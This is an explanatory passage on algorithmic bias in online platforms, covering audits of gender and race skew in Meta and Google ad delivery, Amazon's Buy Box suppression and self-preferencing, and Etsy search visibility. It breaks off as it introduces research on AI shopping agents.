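where p₁ and p₂ are the two shares, p is the share for both adverts together, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of people. Here Z is 1.59, below the threshold of 1.96. To reach the threshold, the gap would have had to be about 6.5 points instead of 5.3. The trials are therefore good evidence that LinkedIn's skew was much smaller than Facebook's, but they can't rule out a modest one.

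Imana and colleagues also tested whether the advertiser's goal caused the skew. They had told Facebook to find people likely to apply, as most employers presumably would. When they asked it to reach as many people as possible instead, the gaps narrowed, but at least two of the three trials for each job still showed a significant difference. This suggests that training on conversions makes the skew worse but isn't its only cause.

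Equally qualified men and women may not be equally interested in a job. Fewer women might apply to Domino's even if everyone saw the advert, in which case Facebook's prediction was partly right. Even then, a woman who wanted the job could miss the chance to apply because she was never shown the advert.

### Political adverts and a public service

Later audits have examined adverts from real campaigns. Bär, Corso and colleagues (2026), in *Gender-based discrepancies in the algorithmic delivery of political ads on social media*, collected over 110,000 adverts that parties and candidates in 25 countries ran on Facebook and Instagram before the 2024 European elections. Although none of the adverts in their main analysis targeted one gender, men made up 54.1 per cent of the people reached by political adverts overall, and the imbalance was greater for populist parties.

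The study measures imbalance as the male share minus the female share. After allowing for country, text and pictures, timing, targeted age groups and competition between advertisers, this gap was 6.2 percentage points wider for populist adverts. That means the male share was about 3.1 points higher, not 6 points higher as the abstract says. Starting from the overall average, the male share would rise from 54.1 to 57.2 per cent.

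Some differences between individual parties were much larger. In Sweden, men made up 71 per cent of the audience for far-right adverts, while women made up 56 per cent of the audience for far-left ones.

These results are weaker evidence about the algorithm than the experiments with job adverts. A populist party may have mostly male followers who share its adverts, or may write in a way that the measures of content don't capture. Ali and colleagues placed the adverts themselves, which kept the advertiser constant. Bär and colleagues could only compare parties that differ in many ways, though the parties' adverts were real and reached far more people.

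The problem also occurs on Google. For *Into the Unknown*, Corpus and Koenecke (2026) worked with an American state agency that used Google Search adverts to promote help for small businesses. The agency wanted to reach men and women equally because women owned fewer businesses, but in 2024 Google consistently showed the adverts more to users it labelled male.

The researchers replaced the campaign with several smaller ones, each with its own budget. Separate budgets for men and women would have left out everyone whose gender Google could not infer. These "unknown" users are more likely to be poor, because people who are seldom online leave little data. The new design included them and reduced the skew at a lower cost than targeting everyone by gender would have.

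### The 2022 American settlement

The American government sued Meta over housing adverts, and the two sides settled in 2022. Meta agreed to build what it calls the variance reduction system, which compares the people who see a housing advert with the people who could have seen it.

The comparison starts with everyone who fits the advertiser's targeting and has recently seen any advert on Meta. Meta works out what share of all those people's advert impressions went to each group over the past 30 days. This is the group's eligible share. Its delivery share is its part of the impressions of this particular advert. The variance is half the sum of the differences:

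variance = ½ × Σ | eligible share − delivery share |

If men and women each have an eligible share of 50 per cent, but women receive 60 per cent of the advert's impressions, the variance is ½ × (0.1 + 0.1) = 0.1, or 10 per cent. A tenth of the impressions would have to move from women to men to make the split equal. The settlement requires the variance to be no more than 10 per cent by gender for 91.7 per cent of adverts with at least 1,000 impressions, and by estimated race for 81 per cent of them.

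Meta meets these targets by changing the bids. If the haulage firm's advert were going mostly to men, the system would raise the firm's bid for users who seem likely to correct the balance. Raising it from $5 to $5.50 would bring the advert's total value for the average woman to 0.065, level with the hospital's. The part of the system that adjusts the bids uses the latest overall variance and a vector that summarises the user. It does not receive anyone's gender or race but, as Baumann points out, the result is much the same as using them directly if the system works. Meta later added age and voluntarily extended the system to adverts for jobs and credit.

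In their 2025 audit, Imana, Shen and colleagues tested the system from outside by running 36 pairs of adverts for things like golf, a hair product and university courses. They labelled one advert in each pair as housing, which switches the system on, and left the other unlabelled. In all 18 pairs that measured race, the variance was above 10 per cent without the system and below 10 per cent with it. In 15 of the 18 pairs that measured gender, the variance was already below 5 per cent without the system.

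The researchers could not see Meta's eligible shares, so they estimated them from the average audience of the adverts labelled as housing. This makes the test partly circular, since adverts tend to lie close to their own average. The advert for the hair product gives more direct evidence. Without the system, 60 to 65 per cent of its impressions went to Black users. That share fell to 43 or 44 per cent when the researchers labelled the advert as housing, but was still 55 to 60 per cent when they labelled it as a job or credit advert. The voluntary version therefore looks much weaker than the one the settlement requires, although the researchers tested the job and credit labels with only this advert, on three audiences.

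The correction also reduced the number of people the adverts reached by 9.82 per cent on average and raised the cost of reaching a thousand people by 12.02 per cent. In four of six comparisons with the hair product, both groups saw less of the advert, including the group that the correction was supposed to help. Achieving equality in this way benefits only the company that has to report it.

Imana and colleagues found several gaps in the settlement that allow such results. It counts impressions instead of people, so an advert shown once each to 100 men and 100 times to one woman would count as balanced. It also gives every advert the same weight, however often it is shown. Using American political adverts from 2024 as a stand-in, they calculated that leaving out the most-shown 19 per cent of adverts would exempt 78.9 per cent of impressions from the race target. They do not show that Meta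 has done this. Guidehouse, an outside firm, checks compliance using summary data from Meta, which also pays it.

The researchers also divided $20 equally among four campaigns, for Black women, Black men, white women and white men. In most trials, this reached more people in each group than the variance reduction system did with the same money. But platforms don't let American advertisers target housing, job or credit adverts by gender or race, because doing so could enable discrimination. The advertisers who most need this method therefore can't use it, though Meta could split the budget for them.

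### The Dutch and French decisions

The settlement does not cover Europe. Global Witness, a London campaign group, paid Facebook to show real vacancies from the job site Indeed with neutral wording and pictures. Facebook showed jobs for electricians and mechanics mostly to men, and those for teachers and hairdressers mostly to women, according to *Meta'nın iş ilanı algoritmasındaki ayrımcılık Hollanda'da tescillendi*, Anadolu Ajansı's October 2026 interview with a lawyer for the Dutch complainants. Tests in the Netherlands and France gave similar results.

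The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights ruled on the Dutch complaint on 18 February 2025, in a decision that MediaLaws identifies as Opinion 2025-17. It found indirect discrimination by gender. Discrimination is indirect when a seemingly neutral rule puts one group at a disadvantage. The Institute said that Meta should have monitored and adjusted its algorithm, according to Dotto's CNN report, *Facebook enables gender discrimination in job ads, European human rights body rules*. The Institute did not find discrimination by age, although the complainants' tests had also shown differences between age groups.

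Meta argued throughout that the Netherlands had no jurisdiction over it. The complainants' lawyer, Berty Bannor, says Meta acknowledged at the hearing that the algorithm uses gender, along with age, interests and location. If so, the evidence in the Dutch case includes Meta's own acknowledgement as well as the pattern in the audiences.

France's equality body, the Défenseur des Droits, reached a similar conclusion on 10 October 2025 (Reuters, *Meta rejects French rights watchdog's ruling against algorithm*, 2025). Global Witness had brought the case with two French women's groups, Fondation des Femmes and Femmes Ingénieures (Digital Watch, *Meta rejects French ruling over gender bias in Facebook job ads*). The equality body recommended that Meta make its job adverts non-discriminatory and gave it three months to report what it had done. A Meta spokesperson said, "We disagree with this decision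 and are assessing our options" (Reuters, via LexisNexis).

The Dutch decision is an opinion and the French one a recommendation; neither is a court order. The French deadline passed early in 2026, but Anadolu Ajansı reported no change to the algorithm that October. Meta had earlier stopped advertisers in the European Union from targeting job adverts by age, gender or postcode, as it had in the United States. The European tests suggest that this was not enough, as Ali and colleagues predicted in 2019. They warned that limits on targeting would not address skew in delivery and could make it matter more, because a broader audience gives the algorithm more choice over who sees an advert.

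### What an advertiser can learn from its own results

Uneven delivery can also mislead advertisers. A shop often tests two adverts by running both and comparing their click rates. According to *Characterizing and Minimizing Divergent Delivery in Meta Advertising Experiments* (2025), an advert's audience depends on both the targeting and Meta's predictions, so the two adverts may reach different people.

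For example, a shoe shop might test one picture of a marathon runner and another of a man walking his dog. Let younger people click on either advert 3 per cent of the time and older people 1 per cent. If Meta shows the runner to an audience that is 80 per cent young, and the dog walker to one that is 20 per cent young, the click rates are

- runner: 0.8 × 3% + 0.2 × 1% = 2.6%
- dog walker: 0.2 × 3% + 0.8 × 1% = 1.4%

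The shop would conclude that the runner advert is nearly twice as good, although each group likes the two adverts equally. If it then spent all its money on that advert, it would probably reach fewer older customers for no good reason.

### When the sales records disappear

A system that learns from conversions needs to know who bought something. In April 2021 Apple began requiring iPhone apps to ask permission before tracking people across other companies' apps and websites. If someone refuses, taps an advert on Facebook and buys a coat on the shop's site, Meta can still record the tap but may not be able to connect it to the sale. If it can't, the training data lacks the label showing that the tap was followed by a purchase, even though the customer behaved as before.

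The damage depends on how the system treats missing sales data. Suppose that 5,000 iPhone owners and 5,000 Android owners see an advert, and 1 per cent of each group, or 50 people, buy the coat. If four fifths of the iPhone owners have refused tracking, Meta might record only 10 of their sales. A model that counts every unrecorded sale as no sale will put the conversion rate at 0.2 per cent for iPhone owners and 1 per cent for Android owners. With a bid of $20 per sale and a quality score of 0.01, the advert's total value falls from 0.21 to 0.05 for iPhone owners. The advert will then lose most auctions to reach them, although they are just as likely to buy as Android owners.

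A more careful approach would exclude the people who refused tracking and train the model on the rest. The 10 sales from the remaining 1,000 iPhone owners give the right rate of 1 per cent, but the estimate is less certain, with a standard error of 0.31 percentage points instead of 0.14. For a shop with a tenth as many customers, the standard error would be about three times as large. The estimate could also be biased if people who allow tracking shop differently from people who refuse.

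An advertiser could easily mistake this for drift, since both make adverts less effective. With drift, the records are complete but the market has changed, so retraining on recent sales should help. Retraining does not restore lost labels, because the new records have the same gap as the old ones.

A shop's own order records can help it tell missing labels from a change in the market. When labels disappear, the conversions that Meta reports drop at once, but actual orders fall only after the model has learned from the incomplete records. When the market changes, reported conversions and actual orders fall together. The difference may be brief, so a shop that starts comparing the two figures weeks later may find both down and be unable to tell why.

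Comparing adverts with different goals provides another check. Apple's rule does not hide clicks on adverts, because they happen inside Meta's app. If adverts optimised for sales get worse after a tracking change and similar adverts optimised for clicks do not, lost labels are the more likely cause. If both get worse, the market may have changed or delivery itself may be faulty. A shop that pays by the impression bears the cost in either case, because it pays the same for an advert shown to the wrong person.

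## Amazon and Etsy: sellers who suddenly lose visibility

A merchant on Amazon or Etsy depends on one company for search results, adverts and checkout. If sales collapse, that company owns most of the records that could explain why. A shop that advertises on Meta can at least compare Meta's figures with its own orders.

### The Buy Box

Merchants who sell the same kettle on Amazon share one product page. Amazon picks one of their offers as the default, and anyone who presses "Add to Cart" or "Buy Now" buys from that merchant. Sellers call the panel with these buttons the Buy Box. Shoppers can click through to the other offers, but few do. *Steering in One Click* (Raval, 2022) quotes an estimate that 80 per cent of Amazon's sales go through the Buy Box. *Determinants and Effects of Buy Box Suppression on Amazon* (Gleason, Zhang and Wilson, 2026) uses a figure of 98 per cent from a lawsuit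 by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), an American competition regulator.

Amazon also sells its own stock, so it competes for the Buy Box it awards. Outside merchants accounted for 60 per cent of its American sales in 2023, and many pay Amazon to store and ship their goods.

Amazon tells sellers that who gets the Buy Box depends on price, delivery, customer service and whether the item is in stock, but it does not publish the weights. According to Feedvisor, a consultancy that Raval relies on, Amazon often rotates the Buy Box, so two equally good sellers might each hold it half the time.

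Waldfogel (2024), in *Amazon Self-preferencing in the Shadow of the Digital Markets Act*, quotes a report that Amazon wrote to show that it complied with European law. In that report, Amazon says that its search ranking uses "objective inputs", gives the top positions to the items customers want to buy and ignores whether Amazon or somebody else sells them. Sellers and other outsiders don't know the full list of inputs or how much recent sales count.

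If recent sales do count, a short interruption can have a lasting effect. Suppose a kettle is third in the search results, with 200 visitors and 10 sales a day. It loses its Buy Box for two days, sales fall to 2 a day, and it slips to eighth place. When the Buy Box returns, eighth place brings only 80 visitors and 4 sales a day. Those sales are normal for eighth place, so popularity bias keeps the kettle there.

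### Tracking 17,754 products every hour

Sometimes Amazon doesn't give the Buy Box to any seller, and the product page shows only a "See All Buying Options" button that leads to a list of offers. Gleason, Zhang and Wilson call this suppression, and they studied what triggers it and what happens to the product afterwards.

Researchers took 10,000 search queries from a public Amazon dataset, looked them up on Google Shopping and found 103,045 products that both Amazon and at least one competitor sold. After watching these for five days, they kept the ones whose price or default seller changed most often. They then tracked 17,754 products every hour from 13 March to 7 May 2024, along with offers from 59,301 competing websites.

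The researchers chose products with frequent changes, which gave them more suppressions to study but made suppression look more common than it is. The Buy Box was missing in 6.4 per cent of the hourly observations, compared with 1.5 per cent in the broader sample from the first five days. Even among the selected products, 81 per cent never lost it.

The median suppression lasted six hours, and 23 per cent of suppressions lasted only one hour. The mean was 48 hours because some lasted a very long time.

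### What triggers a suppression

In an average hour, a product with a Buy Box had about a 0.08 per cent chance of losing it. Gleason and colleagues estimated how much various events added to that risk:

| Event | Added risk in that hour, percentage points |
|---|---|
| The default seller leaves and no other offer is as good | 4.8 |
| The default seller raises its price by 10 per cent or more | 4.3 |
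| The default seller raises its price by 5 to 10 per cent | 1.9 |
| Walmart's price is below the lowest price on Amazon | 0.22 |

A single offer was usually enough to prevent a suppression if its price, seller quality and delivery at least matched those of the offer that had left.

Prices just before a suppression show the same pattern. The lowest price on Amazon was about 6 per cent below the product's average in the 12 hours before the Buy Box disappeared, and 9 per cent above that average in the hour it disappeared. Prices at Walmart, eBay and other competitors stayed within 1 per cent of their averages throughout.

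Events on Amazon appear to raise the risk of suppression in a given hour far more than competitors' lower prices do. But a seller leaves only once, while Walmart can stay cheaper all week. If Walmart's lower price added 0.22 percentage points to the risk in each of the week's 168 hours, it would cause about 0.37 extra suppressions per product, compared with about 0.05 from one departure. The extra risk may instead arise only in the hour when Amazon's price rises above Walmart's, in which case it would not accumulate. The estimate does not distinguish between these two possibilities.

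### What happens after the Buy Box goes

A product that loses its Buy Box may already have been doing badly, so comparing it with an average product would be misleading. Gleason and colleagues compared it with products that still had a Buy Box and a similar recent history of prices, offers and ranks. They gave more weight to the comparison products that had seemed likely to lose their Buy Box, using a version of the propensity weighting described earlier. They studied only suppressions that began when the default seller left and that lasted at least 48 hours. After removing cases without good matches, they had 644 left.

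The researchers searched for each product by name and scored its position from 0 (top of the page) to 1 (not on the page). Within an hour, products without a Buy Box had moved down by 0.178, or about 11 places on a page of 60 results. After 48 hours, they had moved down by 0.292, or about 18 places.

A product's sales rank, its place on Amazon's public bestseller list for its category, did not change for about ten hours. It was 5 per cent worse after a day and 12 per cent worse after two days, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 7 to 17 per cent for the two-day figure. A 12 per cent drop would move a product from 10,000th place to about 11,200th. Sales need not change by the same percentage as rank.

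The products also disappeared from search adverts within 12 hours. But only 0.2 per cent of products had an advert in a search for their own name beforehand. At that rate, one or two of the 644 would have had one at any given time, so this result depends on very few adverts. It agrees with other sources cited by Gleason and colleagues, including the FTC, that list exclusion from adverts as a penalty.

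The order of events suggests that the feedback loop did not cause the first drop in search. If products had lost their positions because they were selling less, sales would have fallen first. Sales rank can lag behind actual purchases by up to 12 hours, but a single hour of lost sales is unlikely to move a product 11 places. More probably, Amazon's search takes the missing Buy Box into account directly. The loop could have contributed to the further drop over the next day.

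A typical suppression lasts six hours and probably worsens a product's sales rank by less than 12 per cent, since that estimate comes from suppressions at least eight times as long. The study covers only the time when the Buy Box is missing, so it can't show how quickly a product recovers or whether it stays in a lower place, like the imaginary kettle.

### Amazon's explanation and the FTC's

Amazon's pricing policy allows it to remove the Buy Box when it finds prices, on or off Amazon, that "harm customer trust". The FTC argues that Amazon removes the Buy Box from merchants who charge less on other sites, and that this discourages discounts and keeps prices high everywhere.

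Gleason and colleagues found some support for the FTC, because a lower price elsewhere did raise the risk of suppression. But the most common triggers were a price rise or the lack of a good offer, which are the reasons Amazon gives publicly. They also summarise a study by Hunold and colleagues, which used 2020 data on 3,500 products. That study also found suppression more likely when a competitor was cheaper, but found none among products that Amazon itself was selling.

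The 2024 results are weaker evidence against the FTC than they appear. The data were collected six months after the FTC sued and five years after Amazon dropped an explicit ban on lower prices elsewhere. Sellers may also have learned not to undercut their Amazon price. Suppose 1,000 merchants would like to charge less on their own websites, but 990 don't because they fear losing the Buy Box. Only the other 10 can lose it for charging less, so the penalty will seem rare even though it deters 990 merchants.

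Gleason and colleagues also looked for changes in competitors' prices in the 48 hours after a suppression and found none. This hardly tests the FTC's argument, since all of these suppressions began when the default seller left Amazon. A merchant who lost the Buy Box because a rival sold out has no reason to raise prices at Walmart. A better test would track, for more than two days, merchants who lost the Buy Box shortly after cutting their price on another site.

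No court has yet decided the case, which the FTC and a group of states filed on 26 September 2023. A year later Judge John Chun dismissed some of the states' claims but let the rest go ahead (Fortune, 2024). He will hold separate proceedings on whether Amazon broke the law and what the remedy should be, according to Tech Policy Press. He has moved the trial from October 2026 to 29 March 2027 (MLex's *US FTC-Amazon antitrust trial pushed back to March 2027* (2025)).

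According to Rhodes (2026), in *Price Fixing*, the FTC contends that Amazon's pricing rules cost American consumers more than $11 billion a year. It says Amazon has used a system called SC-FOD since 2015 to disqualify offers from the Buy Box when it finds a lower price elsewhere. In October 2026, both sides filed requests that could narrow the trial. They responded to each other's requests on 25 November and have until 23 December to reply. Law360's *Scheduling 'Cascade' Hangs Over Amazon's FTC, Calif. Trials* describes a dispute over whether to keep the trial date, because a judge in California has called the January start of a similar case there unrealistic.

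California also alleges that merchants can lose the Buy Box for charging less elsewhere. In August 2026 Amazon asked for judgment in its favour. It argued that Walmart, Target and Costco set their own prices, so nobody can link Amazon's conduct to higher prices in their shops (MLex's *Amazon moves for judgment against California's competition claims* (2026)).

### How much cheaper an outside merchant must be

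The lawsuits are mainly about prices. A separate complaint is that Amazon favours itself, either as a seller or through its own brands, such as Amazon Basics.

Raval examined the first kind of favouritism. He collected 3.5 million offers for 833,667 products in the United States, Britain, Germany and France between December 2020 and January 2021. He then fitted a model that gives each offer a score v, based on its price, stock, ratings, seller and shipper. The probability that offer i wins the Buy Box is

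P(i) = e^(vᵢ) / Σⱼ e^(vⱼ)

where the sum runs over all the offers for the product. For products with more than one offer, the model picked the actual winner 80 per cent of the time.

Raval used the fitted scores to calculate how much cheaper a hypothetical outside merchant, with a million ratings and a perfect score, would have to be to match Amazon. If this merchant paid Amazon to ship its goods, Amazon's system still treated the offer as though it cost 16 per cent more than it did. If the merchant shipped the goods itself, the penalty was 46 per cent. When Amazon charges $25, the merchant would therefore have to charge $21.55 in the first case and $17.12 in the second for an equal chance. For books, the penalties were 61 and 164 per cent.

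The 46 per cent figure may partly reflect slower delivery, because the model had no data on delivery times and goods shipped by merchants often take longer. The 16 per cent figure is better evidence of favouritism, because Amazon ships the goods for both offers and both qualify for its Prime delivery service.

Raval also calculated that removing the preference for Amazon's retail arm, by treating it like a perfect merchant that uses Amazon's warehouses, would cut its share of Buy Boxes by only half a percentage point. Removing the preference for Amazon's shipping as well would cut that share by 7.2 points and lower the average Buy Box price by 0.6 per cent. Merchants who want the Buy Box therefore have a strong reason to pay for Amazon's shipping.

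Jeff Bezos, then Amazon's chief executive, told Congress that Amazon tries to fill the Buy Box with the offer "that we predict the customer would most like". Sales through the Buy Box are a poor test of that prediction because most shoppers buy the default offer, so almost any reasonable choice will seem correct. This is the outcome loop, in which the recommendation itself produces the sale. Amazon could test the prediction by giving the Buy Box to different merchants at random and comparing sales, returns and complaints.

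### Amazon's brands in search results

The Markup's *How We Analyzed Amazon’s Treatment of Its “Brands” in Search Results* examined the second kind of favouritism. In January 2021 the news site ran thousands of popular searches without logging in and analysed the 3,492 that had at least one Amazon product on the first page. Amazon-owned brands, brands sold only on Amazon and Amazon devices all counted as Amazon products.

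| Type of product | Share of places on the page | Share of top places |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon brands and exclusives | 5.8% | 19.5% |
| Competing brands | 76.9% | 20.8% |
| Paid adverts | 17.3% | 59.7% |

The Markup then used a random forest, a model that combines the votes of many decision trees, to predict which of the top two products not marked as adverts ranked first. With data on ratings, reviews, popularity and seller, the model was right 73.2 per cent of the time. Without data on which products were Amazon's, its accuracy fell to 63.5 per cent, a bigger drop than removing any other factor caused. Using only that data, it was right 70.7 per cent of the time.

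Amazon did not dispute the data, but said it does not favour its own brands in search. It told The Markup that listings labelled "featured from our brands" were "merchandising placements", not search results. Listings with this label made up 83.9 per cent of the Amazon products in first place. The Markup replied that they appeared in the same grid as the search results and that the page's code marked them as sponsored.

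Amazon's distinction helps identify the cause, though it may not matter to shoppers. Without the labelled listings, Amazon products would have held first place in about 3 per cent of searches (0.161 × 19.5), plus any in which another Amazon product was next in line. So most of their advantage in first place probably came from positions that Amazon reserved for its brands, rather than from a ranking model that overrated them.

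*Self-Preferencing at Amazon* (Farronato, Fradkin and MacKay, 2023) uses searches by real shoppers, whose results can depend on their location and past purchases. In 2022, 184 frequent Amazon customers installed a browser extension that recorded 3,019 searches with 228,281 results. Within a given search, Amazon's brands ranked 6.2 places higher than other products on average. After adjusting for price, reviews, delivery, availability and how well the title matched the search, the gap was 3.8 places. On the same measure, a paid advert gained 6.6 places. Well-known brands such as Duracell and Pampers had no significant advantage.

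### Why a gap does not prove bias

Farronato and colleagues acknowledge that they could not see how often people clicked on or bought each product, and that these rates might justify the higher positions. Suppose two packs of batteries have the same price and rating, but 6 per cent of people who see Amazon's pack buy it and only 4 per cent buy the other. A neutral system that ranks by expected sales will put Amazon's pack first, but an auditor who can see only the price and rating will find an unexplained gap in their positions.

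An audit can also understate favouritism. In the searches that included them, Amazon's brands averaged 20,134 ratings, compared with 7,644 for other products. If high positions in earlier years brought in some of those ratings, controlling for ratings removes part of the advantage the audit is meant to measure. The true effect of favouritism could therefore be larger or smaller than 3.8 places.

Waldfogel partly got around this problem by tracking the gap over time. He ran 100 common searches every week on 22 of Amazon's national sites from mid-2023 to March 2024, and gathered over 8 million usable listings. Amazon's products ranked on average 24 places higher than their price, ratings and delivery would predict. In September 2023 the European Union designated Amazon a "gatekeeper", which gave it six months to stop favouring its own products. About two months after the designation, the gap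 fell abruptly from 30 places to 20, while the positions of other major brands did not change.

Shoppers probably didn't lose interest in Amazon's brands in a single week, so the drop suggests that Amazon changed how it treated those brands. But when Waldfogel followed the same products over time, they fell by only about two places. Most of the change came from differences in which Amazon products appeared in the results. If Amazon removed some of its best-placed products, the remaining ones may have been less appealing, which would partly explain why the gap shrank. The gap also shrank outside Europe, and the FTC sued Amazon in the same month as the European designation, so the European law may not have been the only cause.

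To call a ranking biased, one first has to say what an unbiased ranking would be. Reimers and Waldfogel (2024) propose a definition based on results. A ranking affects what buyers gain from their purchases and what sellers earn. It is biased if another ranking would do better on a weighted sum of the two:

W = λ × buyers' gain + (1 − λ) × sellers' gain

with λ between 0 and 1. For example, take three possible rankings of the same products, with invented gains in thousands of dollars:

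| Ranking | Buyers' gain | Sellers' gain |
|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 40 |
| B | 80 | 70 |
| C | 75 | 60 |

A is best if buyers matter most, and B is best if buyers and sellers matter equally. C is worse than B for both groups, so no weighting of their interests would make it the best choice. A company might still choose C if it earned more from the products at the top.

Under this definition, Amazon is not at fault merely for placing a popular product of its own first. The definition also explains why platforms have power: shoppers do not read every offer with equal care, so the order affects what they buy. In the study by Farronato and colleagues, shoppers stayed on the first page in 72 per cent of searches and saw only about half the products on a full page, so a product that is moved down can lose most of its buyers. But applying the definition requires data on how position affects sales,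 which platforms rarely release.

An auditor with sales data could also compare products in the same position. If Amazon's batteries sold 3 packs per 1,000 searches when ranked fifth and other brands' batteries sold 4 in that position, Amazon's would be ranked higher than demand warranted.

### Steering and learned error

A company steers commercially when it deliberately gives placements to products that earn it more, as Amazon does with adverts and "featured from our brands". A learned error can occur without that intention, when the model ranks a product too high because it learned from misleading data.

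When a shop deliberately ranks its own products higher, a model trained on the resulting sales can learn to do the same. Suppose a shop reserves first place for its own batteries for a year, and they collect thousands of sales and reviews. The shop then drops the rule, but a model trained on that year's log keeps the batteries near the top. An auditor would find much the same gap between the shop's batteries and competing ones in both years, even though the rule caused it in the first year and the model in the second. Banning the rule would not close the gap unless the shop also corrected the training data or tried other batteries in first place.

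The clearest evidence of steering is a written rule or a label. An abrupt change that affects only the company's own products, like the one Waldfogel found, also suggests steering. If the system shows the displaced products again and updates on how well they sell, a learned error should fade, but steering should persist because it never depended on expected sales.

Adverts are an accepted way to steer shoppers because the seller pays and the shopper sees a label. But sellers have to trust what Amazon tells them about the advert auction. In August 2026 the FTC filed a second lawsuit, alleging that Amazon misled advertisers about how it sets prices. Amazon (2026) denies this and says the average cost of a click on its search adverts stayed flat from 2019 to 2024, after adjusting for inflation.

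### Etsy shops that vanished from search

Etsy is a marketplace for handmade and vintage goods, mostly from small shops. Around 6 November 2025, sellers began to report that their shops had disappeared from its search results and that views had fallen almost to zero. Morton collected their accounts in *Visibility Crisis*, written for a trade site that covers online sellers. One post on Etsy's forum drew more than 600 responses, and another on Reddit drew more than 500. Some sellers said their sales had fallen from over 30 a day to none, just as the Christmas season began.

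A moderator replied on 12 November that Etsy was investigating and would share an update. When Morton wrote, more than three weeks after the trouble began, Etsy had said nothing further.

These reports come from people who chose to post, so they don't measure how many shops lost visibility. On a marketplace with a million shops, if one shop in a thousand loses most of its views in an ordinary week, 1,000 owners will have reason to complain. Once a popular post gives a date and a cause, owners with unrelated problems may add their own reports. The Reddit author's estimate that thousands of shops were affected is a guess.

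Many sellers said that turning on Vacation Mode, which temporarily closes a shop, and then turning it off brought the shop back into search for about 24 hours. A technical fault fits this pattern better than falling demand or a low score that a model had learned from weak sales, since neither would recover for a day because a seller closed and reopened a shop. Perhaps reopening the shop made Etsy add its listings to the search index again, and a daily update then removed them. This is only a guess made without access to Etsy's systems, and a rule that Etsy re-applied every day could produce the same pattern.

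Some sellers suspected artificial intelligence, because Etsy's incoming chief executive had promised more of it at about the same time. Morton notes that there was no clear indication of a link.

### Handmade goods in a larger category

At the start of November, Amazon moved listings from its Handmade section into its general categories. On Amazon's own forum, Seller_t0KQydMn7B5XI, in *Sales Rank Collapse After November 2 Reclassification*, wrote that sales rank was getting worse across almost the whole shop:

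| Date | Reported sales rank |
|---|---|
| 1 November | 5,678 |
| 5 November | 8,489 |
| 7 November | 12,489 |
| 10 November | 23,467 |
| 15 November | 45,765 |
| Day of the post | almost 70,600 |

The seller had made no sales that day from nearly 2,000 listings and asked Amazon when the promised improvements would arrive. The explanations below came from other sellers, not from Amazon.

One pointed out that the old rank compared handmade goods only with each other, while the new one included everything in the category. A mug that still sells twice a week might go from 5,000th among handmade items to 70,000th among all kitchenware. But a larger category alone should cause one sudden jump, and this rank got worse over two weeks. A steady decline fits falling sales better, since a product that sells nothing slips a little whenever another product sells. Amazon may also have moved the listings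 in stages.

Other sellers blamed the market. Gold and silver had become much more expensive, and one jeweller who was getting about the normal number of views thought buyers had grown cautious. Another had read that ordinary Amazon merchants were having a terrible November too. A third said sales had fallen from two or three a day to one in a week. One seller also said that Amazon's AI shopping assistant, Rufus, was now influencing what people find.

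The first seller's post lists "same traffic patterns" among the things that had not changed. If this means that as many people as before were visiting the listings, lost visibility was not the problem, and something else had stopped visitors from buying. If it means only that the seller had not changed any advertising, it doesn't show whether the listings lost visibility.

### Records that could identify the cause

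A marketplace could separate these explanations by breaking sales into four parts:

orders = searches × appearances per search × clicks per appearance × orders per click

Suppose shoppers search Etsy for mugs 10,000 times a day. A shop's mug appears in 20 per cent of those searches, 5 per cent of the appearances lead to a click, and 4 per cent of the clicks lead to an order, so the shop gets 100 visits and 4 orders a day. If searches fall by half, or if Etsy shows the mug in 10 per cent of searches instead of 20, the shop gets 50 visits and 2 orders. A seller who sees only visits and orders cannot tell a weak market from lost visibility, but Etsy also has the number of searches and the share in which the mug appeared.

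| Cause | Searches for the product | Appearances per search | Who is affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault | Unchanged | Drop suddenly, often to almost nothing, and rise after a repair | Unrelated shops at the same time |
| Policy change | Unchanged | Drop on the day the rule takes effect and stay low | Listings that the rule covers |
| Falling demand | Fall | Roughly unchanged | Most sellers of the product, often on other sites too |
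| Feedback loop | Unchanged | Decline in steps, after clicks or sales have fallen | Single listings, while close rivals gain |

On this evidence, the Etsy reports look most like a fault. The Handmade reports could fit any row except perhaps the first. Amazon could narrow down the explanations by recalculating each product's rank within the old Handmade group. If that rank had stayed the same, the larger category would explain the change. If it had fallen, Amazon could check the product's number of appearances per search to see whether shoppers were still seeing it.

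The company's internal records would settle some cases. A log of software changes gives the date of a new rule or model, and the search index shows whether a listing could appear in results. Outside researchers could do part of this by tracking a random sample of shops every hour, as Gleason and colleagues did with products. The tracking would need to start before shops lost visibility, because a sample of shops that complained afterwards leaves out those that were unaffected.

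One cause can also lead to another. If a fault hides a shop for three weeks, the shop loses three weeks of clicks and sales, and the ranking model may place it lower because of that loss even after the fault is repaired. Etsy could test for this by giving a random half of the restored shops extra exposure for a week. If those shops still ranked higher than the other half a month later, the lost sales had been lowering their rank. If both halves stayed equally low, the cause would be something else, perhaps a rule or weaker demand.

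## AI shopping agents: market shares that change with the model

Amazon and Etsy decide what shoppers see first, but most shoppers still choose for themselves. An AI shopping agent can make that choice for them. Guo, Xu and Zhang (2026), in *Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition*, distinguish between assistance and delegation. With assistance, the AI draws up a shortlist and the customer picks from it, as with ChatGPT's shopping research. With delegation, the AI picks the product and the customer only approves the purchase. Amazon's Alexa for Shopping is moving towards delegation, since it can fill a cart and handle routine purchases.

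A recommender trained on clicks and sales learns from a shop's own customers. If they stop buying a kettle, the recommender will score it lower after its next training. A language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, learns mainly from a huge amount of general text. Any preference it has for a brand or a high rating comes from that training, so the shop's customers can't correct it by buying something else.

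One model may also choose for many people. If two kettles are almost equally good, perhaps 52 customers in 100 would buy the first and 48 the second. A model that rates the first slightly higher might buy it for nearly all 100. *LLM Consumer Behavior Theory* (2026) suggests that demand may be this uniform even when customers use models from different companies, because the leading models learn from largely overlapping texts and have similar designs.

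Mistakes also become uniform. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026), a study of freight markets, cites a result by Kleinberg and Raghavan. They showed that a group can be worse off when everyone adopts the same algorithm, even if it works better than any alternative available to each member, because they all make the same errors. In the freight study's market, where prices and capacities responded to the agents' choices, the agents agreed to an extreme degree on the first day. Whether they continued to agree depended on the market's rules, not on the models.

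### A mock shop with eight products

Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) built a mock online shop called ACES to measure what AI shopping agents buy. They first posted their paper, *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, in August 2025. The October version focuses on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash.

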